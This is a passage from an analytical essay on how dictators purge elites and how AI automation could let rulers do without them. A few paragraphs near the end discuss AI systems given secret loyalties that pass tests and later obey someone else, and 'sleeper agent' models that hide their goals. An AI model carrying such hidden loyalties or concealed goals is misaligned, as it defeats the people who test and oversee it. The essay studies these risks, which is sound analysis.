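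In Sudduth's model, *p*₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p*₂ is the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the elites alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). Elites will tolerate the purge if waiting leaves them with at least as good a chance as acting now, so the largest purge they will accept is

*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler can set *c* at 1.5, which reduces next year's chance to 20 per cent, so the elites gain nothing by rebelling now. If the chances were 60 per cent today and 50 per cent next year, the elites would rebel immediately whether or not he purged them. Sudduth's rulers can purge openly, whereas Svolik's succeed because their allies cannot see clearly what the rulers are doing.

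To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 rulers in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. The data cover purges of officers and security chiefs who were popular, critical of the ruler or suspected of plotting. They exclude purges of anyone who fought the ruler during the coup that brought him to power. Rulers carried out such purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten.

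Sudduth treats a recent successful coup as a sign that elites are weak. Everyone has just seen that enough armed people support the new ruler, so for a while few will join a plot against him. Rulers who had taken power by coup were significantly less likely than others to fall to another coup during about their first three years, and significantly more likely to purge during about their first six. Rulers who had come to power in other ways faced their highest coup risk at the start, when they purged least.

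Sudduth also estimated each ruler's coup risk in each year and compared it with the usual level in his country. Purges were more common and reached higher ranks when the risk was lower than usual. The published odds ratio implies that each extra percentage point of risk lowered the odds of a purge at the highest level by about 9 per cent. The effect is substantial, but the estimates of coup risk depend partly on whether the ruler came to power by coup, so the two tests are not independent.

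Mugabe's dismissal of Mnangagwa, whose allies could still use the army, shows the danger Sudduth describes.

### Founders, prison and execution

In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied individual members of the most powerful body in each of 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. The sample includes the Soviet Politburo, Hitler's cabinets and China's Politburo Standing Committee. They define a purge as expulsion from that body and from every other leading post, and "founders" as people who belonged to the body when the regime began.

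| Fate | Founders | Later arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Not purged | 99 | 382 |
| Purged without further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Purged and exiled | 9 | 1 |
| Purged and imprisoned | 23 | 8 |
| Purged and executed | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 145 | 427 |

Rulers purged 32 per cent of founders and 11 per cent of later arrivals. The gap remained after Goldring and Matthews adjusted for age, time in office, military background and differences between countries. Founders were about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to be purged, depending on the model.

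Founders bargain for their posts while the ruler still needs them, so they start with more power than people he appoints later. They can fill a new ministry or command with their own followers, whereas a successor inherits the previous holder's. They also know one another from the struggle for power, which makes it easier to judge who would join a plot. These advantages make founders both harder to purge and more dangerous to the ruler, though in these data the danger seems to have mattered more.

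Prison was the most common punishment for the founders whom rulers purged. Leaving a dismissed rival free can be risky. In Angola, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him free. Alves attempted a coup in 1977, which failed only after Cuban troops intervened. An exiled rival can also cause trouble, as Trotsky did by campaigning against Stalin from abroad.

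Executing a rival removes him permanently but frightens everyone else. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next. He overthrew Macías in 1979 and had him shot. Prison cuts a rival off from his followers, and he can still be released.

In Goldring and Matthews's simulations, a purged civilian founder of average age had a 55 per cent chance of prison and a 3 per cent chance of execution. A later arrival had a 23 per cent chance of prison and a 44 per cent chance of execution. The evidence that rulers prefer imprisoning founders to letting them go is weaker, and there is no clear evidence that they prefer prison to exile.

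The preference for prison over execution may partly reflect how the study counts punishments. It records the worst punishment a person received within three years of leaving the ruling body. Stalin had Kamenev, Zinoviev and Rykov shot more than seven years after they lost their leading posts, so their deaths fall outside that period. Some rulers may spare a founder while his followers are still powerful and kill him after they lose power.

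In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews present Xi as a typical case because he imprisoned rivals such as Bo Xilai, the former party chief of Chongqing. They also suggest that executing Mohammed bin Nayef would have alarmed the rest of the Saudi royal family in a way that detaining him did not.

### Partners in a coup

Founders who helped seize power by force have already shown they are willing to overthrow a ruler. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) follows 289 elites in 32 ruling bodies set up after coups that replaced a whole regime. The data run from 1948 to 2000 and cover only the first ruler after each coup.

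| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged |
|---|---|---|
| Commander who helped lead the coup | 82 | 17% |
| Commander who did not | 114 | 4% |
| Civilian who helped lead the coup | 9 | 11% |
| Civilian who did not | 84 | 14% |

"Commanders" here include heads of the police and secret services. Goldring and Matthews expected a new ruler to spare most commanders and purge civilians more readily, because he needs commanders against foreign enemies and crowds. They expected commanders who had helped lead the coup to be an exception, because he has more to fear from them. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated the yearly chance of a purge at about 6.4 per cent for these commanders and 0.5 per cent for the others.

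They had also expected civilian plotters to be at greatest risk, but the data did not support this. Only nine people were civilian plotters, and five of them belonged to the Czechoslovak Communist Party, whose civilian leaders took power together in 1948. The difference between the two groups of commanders is also based on few purges, 14 in one group and 4 in the other.

Iraq shows how hard it can be to identify the most dangerous partner. After the 1968 coup, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led it with him. He kept Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part. Saddam forced him to resign in 1979.

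### Moving officials instead of dismissing them

The rulers in these studies could also reshuffle officials, as Mnangagwa has done with several of the officers who brought him to power. Baturo and Olar compared the effects of reshuffles and dismissals using the careers of 25,745 cabinet members under 402 autocrats in 109 countries, from 1967 to 2020.

They found that both practices are routine. In a typical year, an autocrat dismissed about one in seven cabinet members and reshuffled another one in seven. The averages are higher, at 22 per cent for dismissals and 18 per cent for reshuffles, because a few rulers replaced large parts of their cabinets. Rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed an average of 18 per cent a year, compared with 32 per cent for the rest.

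Baturo and Olar then tested whether these rates predicted which rulers would lose office the following year. They adjusted for each ruler's age and time in power, the type of regime, the economy, protests and failed coups.

| Change in the cabinet | Ruler's predicted chance of losing office |
|---|---|
| From no dismissals to the highest rate | Rises from 6.5% to 23.5% |
| From no reshuffles to the highest rate | Falls from 12% to 4% |

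These comparisons are between extremes, and few rulers replace a whole cabinet in one year. For a more ordinary change, the estimates imply that dismissing another tenth of the cabinet raises the odds of losing office by about 17 per cent, while reshuffling another tenth lowers them by about 14 per cent. The extra dismissals would raise an 8 per cent chance of losing office to just over 9 per cent. The effect is modest in any one year but could add up over a long reign.

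Baturo and Olar argue that elites learn from how the ruler treats their colleagues. If he keeps dismissing people, those who remain expect to be next and have less to lose by plotting. An official who expects to be moved to another post has a reason to wait, and moving him separates him from his followers. Higher dismissal rates went with more coup attempts and lower national income per person, whereas reshuffles had no clear link to either. Low income may partly be a cause of the dismissals, because rulers often blame ministers for a failing economy.

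Their main example is Belarus. Alexander Lukashenko had eight heads of the security police, still called the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Two became secretaries of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two went to run state companies, and only one retired. In 2020 a rigged election set off protests that his officials had failed to foresee, and he moved those responsible for the failure to other posts. The only notable defector was a former culture minister. Lukashenko also had Russia's backing and police willing to beat protesters, so it is hard to say how much the reshuffles helped him.

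Within the same Soviet system, Brezhnev and Mikhail Gorbachev treated the officials they replaced differently. Under Brezhnev, 59 of the 62 regional party secretaries who were replaced between 1965 and 1976 got other posts. Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, relied much more on dismissals. In August 1991 his KGB chief and prime minister learned that he planned to replace them and attempted a coup, which failed but hastened his fall.

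Baturo and Olar also examined communist Politburos up to 1991. A leader's chance of losing office was 40 percentage points higher at the highest rate of dismissals than at the lowest. They found no significant effect of reshuffles, but they could identify only 25 reshuffled officials.

The researchers repeated the test with members who died in office, to check whether ordinary turnover explained the Politburo result. They found no statistically significant effect, which they take as reassuring. But the estimated effect of deaths was almost as large as that of dismissals, and much less precise. The check therefore cannot rule out that losing colleagues for any reason is associated with a leader's fall.

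### After a failed coup

A failed coup gives the ruler a reason and a good opportunity to purge. It exposes some of his enemies and shows others that he can win. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (then writing as Koga) argued that failed coups, like successful ones, temporarily weaken elites. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin found that dictators often increase their personal power quickly after surviving a coup attempt.

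Laure Bokobza and four co-authors studied more than 23,000 ministerial careers. In *The Morning After*, on the JOP Blog, they report that rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup, compared with years without an attempt. Defence and foreign ministers, vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers were at particular risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Long-serving loyalists with minor portfolios were no more likely than usual to lose their posts.

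In *Replication of The Morning After*, Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) reproduced these results and confirmed them with several other statistical methods. The effect on the whole cabinet was no longer statistically significant in one demanding version, which added measures of counterbalancing to all the original controls.

Authoritarian leaders who punish a failed coup more severely seem to stay in office longer. Easton and Siverson (2018) found this pattern in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, but found no such advantage for elected leaders. In Cameroon, for example, members of the Republican Guard tried to overthrow President Paul Biya in 1984. He disbanded the force, and most of the officers who had defected were executed or given long prison terms. Biya ruled for decades afterwards.

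This seems to contradict Baturo and Olar's finding that dismissals are dangerous, but in their data the link between dismissals and losing office disappeared after failed coups. Reshuffles were even more strongly linked to survival in those cases, so a ruler may do best to remove the plotters and move many of the others to new posts.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies measure different things. Matthews points out in *Political purges and their importance for dictators* that scholars disagree about whether demotion counts as a purge or whether the victim must at least be jailed. The studies also cover different officials. Sudduth's data would include the fall of a general like Zhang Youxia. Cabinet data would omit it because he was not a minister, and Goldring and Matthews's data on China would omit it because he never sat on the Politburo Standing Committee.

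Baturo and Olar's cabinet data have a similar problem. A minister who leaves and never returns counts as dismissed, even if he retired or the ruler made him an ambassador. Yet they call that kind of appointment a reshuffle when they describe Belarus. A minister who leaves and later returns counts as reshuffled. This includes Nguza Karl-i-Bond, the foreign minister of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), who was sentenced to death in 1977 and got his old job back in 1979. Counting such ministers as dismissed does not change the main results, but the lack of data on posts outside the cabinet is harder to correct for.

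Coup risk also seems to affect ministers and officers differently. Oswald and colleagues found that rulers replaced more ministers when their estimated coup risk was high, whereas Sudduth found that they purged fewer officers. A ruler who fears a coup might do both, since most ministers do not command troops. However, the result for ministers disappeared when Oswald and colleagues compared each ruler only with himself at other times, so it may reflect differences between rulers more than reactions to danger.

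Survivorship affects all comparisons of long and short reigns. A ruler who lasts twenty years has had time to replace his predecessor's people with his own. One who falls after two years may have dismissed many ministers simply because he was new. Baturo and Olar adjust for time in office, which helps, but they cannot observe how secure each ruler was at the start. Kroeger (2018) argues in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* that leaders of dominant parties have less freedom to reshuffle their cabinets than personalist rulers do. Frequent reshuffles may therefore indicate that a ruler is already strong.

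Rulers' reasons for purging can make purges look dangerous or protective even when they have no effect. Suppose there are 100 secure rulers, of whom 5 per cent fall each year, and 100 threatened rulers, of whom 20 per cent fall, whether or not they purge. If 20 of the secure and 60 of the threatened rulers purge, about 16 per cent of those who purge will fall, compared with 10 per cent of the others, so purging looks dangerous. If 60 of the secure and 20 of the threatened rulers purge instead, purging looks protective, because about 9 per cent of those who purge will fall, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

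Sudduth's evidence suggests that rulers often purge officers when their own hold on power is already fairly safe, which would make military purges look safer than they are. Cabinet dismissals may look more dangerous than they are if ministers more often lose their jobs in a crisis.

### What the data cannot show about cause

Researchers cannot assign purges to dictators at random, so they compare rulers who chose differently. They can adjust for income, protests and past coups, but they cannot observe how loyal the generals are in private or what the ruler has heard about them. Baturo and Olar repeated their analysis using only differences within countries and found much the same results. They also found that neither dismissals nor reshuffles predicted a ruler's death from natural causes, though both might have if a hidden factor had affected every kind of exit. Both tests make their explanation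 more plausible, but Baturo and Olar acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

They also could not explain why some rulers reshuffle their ministers and others dismiss them. Threats, institutions and the rulers' backgrounds accounted for little of the difference, and the researchers suspect that personality matters. If so, a calm ruler might keep his ministers and also avoid the mistakes that bring dictators down, even if keeping the ministers did not protect him.

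Failed coups come closer to a natural experiment, because bad weather or a broken telephone connection can decide whether an attempt succeeds. But Bokobza and her co-authors compare years with a failed attempt to years with none, and luck has less to do with whether anyone attempts a coup. Some of the extra dismissals might have happened anyway, because the tensions that led to the attempt were already dividing the cabinet.

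Yearly rates also don't show when rulers combine methods, as Putin did when he reshuffled Shoigu and purged Shoigu's subordinates. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, calls for more work on how dictators combine such strategies.

Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to a particular dismissal. Mugabe dismissed two vice-presidents, Mujuru in 2014 and Mnangagwa in 2017. The two cases look the same in a count of cabinet dismissals because the data do not record which vice-president had the army commanders' support.

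## How automation could let a ruler do without elites

Whenever a ruler in these data removed an official, he had to give the work to someone else. Stalin promoted young engineers and Hitler promoted Keitel, and each newcomer gained some of the job's power. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a ruler may one day be able to give the work to machines instead.

### The argument that rulers could stop needing people

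*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the same premise as Frantz and Ezrow, that even dictators rely on other people, who therefore hold some power. AI that outperformed the best human experts could do those people's work, and its makers could build it to obey one person. A ruler with such AI would not have to earn and keep the loyalty of human subordinates, and once secure he could replace even the allies who had helped him. The paper is mainly about people seizing power, including in democracies, but the reasoning also applies to a dictator who already has it.

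Davidson and his co-authors do not expect AI systems to obey leaders by default, because many people will want the systems to follow the law. They give several reasons why leaders might prevail anyway. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to insist that military robots obey him. Rules are also hard to write for a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. An established autocrat would face less resistance from courts and legislators.

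*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans it. It argues that security forces restrain governments because soldiers and police can overthrow a government that antagonises them, or leave it undefended when others try to. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Automation weakens both restraints, and governments have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping up with rival states. Elites may therefore struggle to tell whether a ministry's new software is meant to improve efficiency or to help the ruler grab power, just as the allies in Svolik's theory struggle to interpret a new guard regiment.

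In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" among the ways AI could concentrate power. Drawing on selectorate theory, they argue that a dictator's supporters can now abandon or overthrow him, but could not if machines did their work. They also think such a regime could last much longer. Human officials age, make friends and change their minds, whereas a regime could store a copy of a loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

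The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when these works appeared in early 2025. Davidson and colleagues noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. AI has progressed quickly since then, but much faster at office work than at physical work such as policing streets.

### Administration and information

To replace the officials who carry out a ruler's decisions, AI would have to handle permits, tax bills and appointments from start to finish and detect when something had gone wrong. By late 2026 AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could sort and summarise documents much faster than any ministry's staff. So the technology exists to automate much routine administration.

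Governments have been slower to hand over authority. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reported in March 2025 that at least 72 local governments in China had deployed the AI model DeepSeek. They were using it for services to the public and to businesses, though officials expected its role to expand quickly. An assistant that drafts replies for a clerk does not replace the clerk or his superiors, but it may make it harder for them to stall, because software that tracks every file also shows who is delaying it.

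AI can also do work that a state never had the staff to do. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use, and that cheap AI labour would make it easier to enforce laws selectively against opponents. For example, if AI could prepare a case against every Russian oligarch, Putin could keep the cases on file and choose later whom to prosecute.

Security chiefs and party officials gain leverage by deciding what information reaches the ruler. Khrushchev had no reliable warning of the 1964 plot to remove him because the head of the KGB had joined it. An automated substitute would have to collect reports, intercepts and bank records and explain them to the ruler without going through the security chief. AI is already good at reading and summarising such material, but much of it still comes from people, who can leave things out.

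The ruler could also control what elites learn about one another. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a military in which nearly all officers rely on the same AI adviser, so that plotters who hacked it could tell them all at once that a coup had already succeeded. A ruler who controlled the adviser could use it to announce that a coup had failed, much as Hitler used the radio in July 1944 to show that he had survived the attempt to kill him.

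### Policing and fighting

New weapons have made a military elite obsolete before. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their place in society in the nineteenth century once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat the best swordsmen. But the new army was still made up of people, and Japan's rulers came to depend on the officers who led it. Carvalho worries that robots could separate military power from people altogether.

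Machines that replaced a commander's troops would have to patrol streets, search buildings, arrest people and defeat any human soldiers who sided with the plotters. A ruler might not need many. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A dictator could perhaps protect himself with an automated guard around the capital and an ordinary army elsewhere. Mugabe's Presidential Guard was useless to him because its commander was close to Chiwenga, and an automated guard would have no such commander.

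In late 2026, physical work of this kind was much further from automation than office work. No government appears to have replaced a palace guard, a riot squad or an army brigade with machines. Drones have transformed warfare, but people still supply them, choose most of their targets and hold the ground afterwards. Davidson and his co-authors cite an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, which mass production might cut to less than $1. They add that matching humans at all physical tasks would require significant technical progress.

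Surveillance is the form of automation that governments have bought on a large scale. According to a March 2026 study cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), eleven African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance systems. These systems help police find people, but officers still have to arrest them.

### Money and legitimacy

AI could weaken business owners if it produced a large share of national income and the ruler controlled it, because the ruler would then depend less on their investment and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to today's rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on their citizens. In late 2026, no state was close to relying on AI for its income, and private companies owned most of the leading systems. Carvalho expects such companies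 to become powerful political actors, so automation might create new business elites for a ruler to deal with while weakening the old ones.

Oil gave Saudi kings revenue that did not depend on taxpayers, but half-brothers who commanded troops could still constrain King Saud. If income from AI works the same way, it would help a ruler against business owners but do little for him against generals.

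Legitimacy is the hardest of the five to automate. Nazarbayev's endorsement helped Tokayev in 2019, and the Saudi clerics' ruling helped Faisal in 1964, because people believed these men had standing of their own. AI can already write propaganda and argue with millions of people individually, which may help a ruler look popular. But people learn nothing from the endorsement of a system they know he controls. Public contempt is most dangerous to a dictator when his soldiers share it, so a ruler whose forces cannot desert him may need less legitimacy.

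### The worked example with machines

In the earlier worked example, an official's position was worth 10 to him and a failed revolt left him at −20. If the ruler took everything, revolt was worthwhile when its chance of success was above 0.667. The chance was 0.9, so the ruler had to proceed in small steps.

One way to arrive at 0.9 is to suppose that the plotters are certain to win if the ruler's guards stand aside, and have a 0.6 chance if the guards fight. With a 75 per cent chance that the guards stand aside, the overall chance is

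0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Now the ruler replaces the guards with machines that fight no better but never stand aside. A revolt's chance of success falls to 0.6, so its expected value is 30 × 0.6 − 20, or −2. Losing his whole position would leave the official at 0, so he gives it up rather than revolt.

| What the ruler does | Chance needed for revolt to pay | Does it pay at 0.9? | Does it pay at 0.6? |
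|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 of 10 | 0.967 | No | No |
| Takes 4 of 10 | 0.867 | Yes | No |
| Takes all 10 | 0.667 | Yes | No |
| Takes all 10 and imprisons the official | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The ruler no longer needs to act gradually or to pretend that each power grab is the last. A total seizure becomes safe once the chance that the guards stand aside falls below one in six, so he doesn't need perfectly loyal forces. Automating only part of the guard might be enough.

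In this example, automation lets the ruler take everything from elites who submit, but he cannot safely threaten to imprison or kill them too, as the last row of the table shows. An official who expects prison whether or not he resists has nothing to lose, so he will revolt at almost any chance of success. Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea for roughly this reason. The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, and nobody knows how far real machines would reduce a plot's chances.

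Boix and Svolik's model supports the same conclusion, because automated forces would add to the power that the ruler controls personally. With enough of that power, he would stay in office even if every ally defected.

### Capturing officials is easier than replacing them

A ruler needs much less advanced technology to capture an official than to replace him, because AI that cannot run a tax service may still be able to monitor the person who does. Bypassing an official requires something in between. A minister might keep his title and staff while software run from the ruler's office made the decisions.

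Automation could weaken an official even if it never replaced him, as long as he and the ruler both knew that it could. An official can demand at most roughly what the ruler would lose if he left. Suppose the ruler would lose 10 units of revenue while a new head of the tax service learned the job. The current head can then hold out for concessions worth up to 10. If software could keep most of the service running, the ruler would lose perhaps 3, and the head could hold out for no more than that.

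Collective threats would lose force in the same way. If Germany's senior commanders had resigned together in 1938, as Beck wanted, Hitler would have struggled to replace them all just before a war. A ruler whose computers could do much of the staff officers' planning would have less to fear if they resigned together.

AI might also make it harder for elites to find out who else would act against the ruler. Plotters leave traces when they send messages, move money or meet people they rarely see, as Bukharin did when he visited Kamenev in 1928. Human informers can follow only a limited number of conversations, but AI could compare every senior official's calls, payments and locations and flag unusual changes.

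A small increase in the risk of exposure from each approach can make a plot much harder to keep secret. If a plotter must sound out ten people and each approach has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the ruler, the plot stays secret about 82 per cent of the time. If monitoring raises the risk to 10 per cent, that falls to about 35 per cent. Officials who know this may decide not to approach anyone.

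MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI lie detection is already being tested. They list exposing coup plotters as a possible benefit of surveillance, because a coup can also destroy a free government. The same tools would protect a dictator, though. They also expect AI to be good at finding compromising information for blackmail, which rulers have long used to capture officials.

Monitoring on this scale would produce many false alarms. Researchers quoted in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* argue that an autocrat has to choose between a loose setting that flags many innocent people and a strict one that misses real opponents. If ten of 10,000 officials were plotting, a system that flagged nine of them and 1 per cent of the innocent would produce about 109 names, about 100 of them innocent. A ruler who dismissed all 109 might create new enemies, since Baturo and Olar found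 that frequent dismissals go with a higher risk of losing office. He might do better to watch them more closely or move them to posts where they could do no harm.

### How China already monitors officials

The best-documented attempts to monitor officials with AI come from China, where they are part of the anti-corruption campaign. An early system called Zero Trust cross-referenced data on the work and private lives of government employees. According to Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, it helped catch 8,721 officials even though the authorities had limited it to 30 counties and cities. Officials resisted the system, evidently aware of the threat it posed to them.

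Newer tools are more widely available. Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) reports that in March 2025 discipline inspectors in the north-eastern city of Suihua used DeepSeek to search records of old-age subsidies and found a network of fraudulent claims. Xi had called for better anti-corruption tools that January. National guidelines followed that propose using AI to flag suspicious bids for public contracts and to supervise the committees that choose the winners, according to NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*. StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI To Root Out Bidding Corruption* presents one conviction, which led to a sentence of two and a half years in November 2025, as a success for AI-assisted monitoring.

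Some systems look for political problems as well as theft. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article from the party's discipline newspaper, describes a platform that monitors the "political ecology" of party committees in one city. It combines more than 90 kinds of data from 27 organisations, automatically calculates an index for each committee and issues warnings graded by risk. The index may need little or no AI, but it lets inspectors regularly assess the people who run the city.

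Demand for monitoring is likely to grow. A party resolution published on 1 November 2026 calls for closer oversight of officials throughout their careers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Communist Party tightens oversight of officials* (2026). *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026) adds that superiors are to judge officials partly by their everyday remarks and social contacts. Investigators are to look into family wealth that exceeds legitimate income and routinely check relatives' businesses. The party could do this without AI, but human inspectors could examine only a fraction of its millions of officials in such detail.

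Most of these accounts rely on Chinese officials or state media, who have reason to advertise successes. The cases concern subsidies and contracts, and there is no public evidence that AI uncovered a plot or contributed to the fall of Zhang Youxia. AI detection is more relevant to elite politics as a tool for selective punishment. It gives a ruler evidence against more people, so he can prosecute some and leave the others afraid. In a note on a translated Chinese article about AI and corruption, Cowhig (2026) observes that the results always depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal.

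### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful measurement of AI's effect on political control deals with protesters, not elites. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 purchases from facial recognition firms by police and other security agencies.

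They first asked whether unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Growing cities might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a particular place protest too. Unrest they could attribute to the weather had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

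The researchers also tested whether the purchases worked. Comparing unrest before and after would be misleading, because governments buy the technology where they expect trouble. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it had less effect in prefectures that already owned more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect by about a quarter, and buying cameras as well reduced it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result was not just due to better-run local governments.

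The evidence that unrest led to purchases is stronger than the evidence that the purchases reduced unrest. The estimate of one quarter is imprecise and, in its basic version, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Prefectures also chose how much to buy, so unmeasured differences between them may still affect the estimate. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

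The study also found that police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. A force with fewer officers on the street has fewer people who could refuse to act against a crowd, as the Romanian army did in 1989. But these were junior police, and the study does not cover whether their commanders became more obedient.

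Newer work makes the effect on protest look less certain. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests and has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital surveillance has spread. This does not refute the earlier study, because there might have been even more protests without the cameras. In a mathematical model by Gomes (2026), a highly autocratic regime and rapid AI progress can support each other, but only if surveillance is effective. If it is not, deeper autocracy goes with declining technology and lower output. The model's results are simulations, so they cannot show which path China is on.

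## Why automated rule could still depend on people

A ruler who replaced his guards and officials with machines would still need people to build the machines, supply their chips and keep them running. Those people might gain the leverage that generals and ministers lose. The machines might also make mistakes or fail to follow orders, and the elites they threaten might act against him before the machines are ready.

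### The people who supply the machines

The engineers who train a ruler's AI may be the people most dangerous to him, because they could betray him without his noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that developers could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passed every test and later obeyed somebody else. Researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. A ruler who relied on one team of engineers would face a new form of the guardianship dilemma.

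He could respond as rulers have responded to generals, for example by paying two teams to inspect each other's work. If AI became good enough to do the engineering, he could replace most of the engineers too. But he would then have to trust the systems that did the work, and whoever had trained them.

Chip makers and data-centre operators have less to bargain with. Few countries can make advanced AI chips, so most autocrats would have to buy them abroad, and a foreign government could cut off the supply. But installed chips would keep working for years, so the damage would come slowly, as it does when business owners stop investing. An operator could switch off a data centre at once, but soldiers could occupy the building, and the operator couldn't move it abroad.

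New elites may also strengthen the ruler. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, José Kaire (2026) argues that a new source of wealth lets a leader bring in new allies and weaken established elites. His main example is China, where one of Xi's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs, such as Jack Ma. If the new elites' success depends on Xi, they could become an alternative base of support for him. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this will go.

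His argument extends his research on dictatorships that opened up their economies. He found that leaders who faced strong elites often compensated them for the reforms by cracking down on outsiders, while leaders who faced weak elites didn't need to. If AI has similar effects, a ruler with powerful generals might compensate them for his gaining new allies by repressing outsiders.

Stalin's young engineers owed Stalin their posts, which fits Kaire's argument. But Khrushchev promoted Brezhnev for almost two decades, and Brezhnev still plotted against him once he had supporters of his own. AI executives would find it harder to do what Brezhnev did unless they could win over people with weapons.

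### When a supplier refuses

A dispute in the United States is the best test so far of whether an AI supplier can refuse a government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and thought existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

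The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February 2026, at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

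Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". This suggests the threat was partly a bargaining tactic.

Anthropic could not stop the Defense Department from using the copies of Claude it already had. The restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, alter it or switch it off. A general who refuses an order may be joined by his troops, but a government still has the AI after its supplier refuses.

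The department also found replacements fairly quickly. By 10 September it had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic kept some leverage because its technology was good. Even after the ban, officials discussed working with it on its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in the spring.

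Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to block certain uses.

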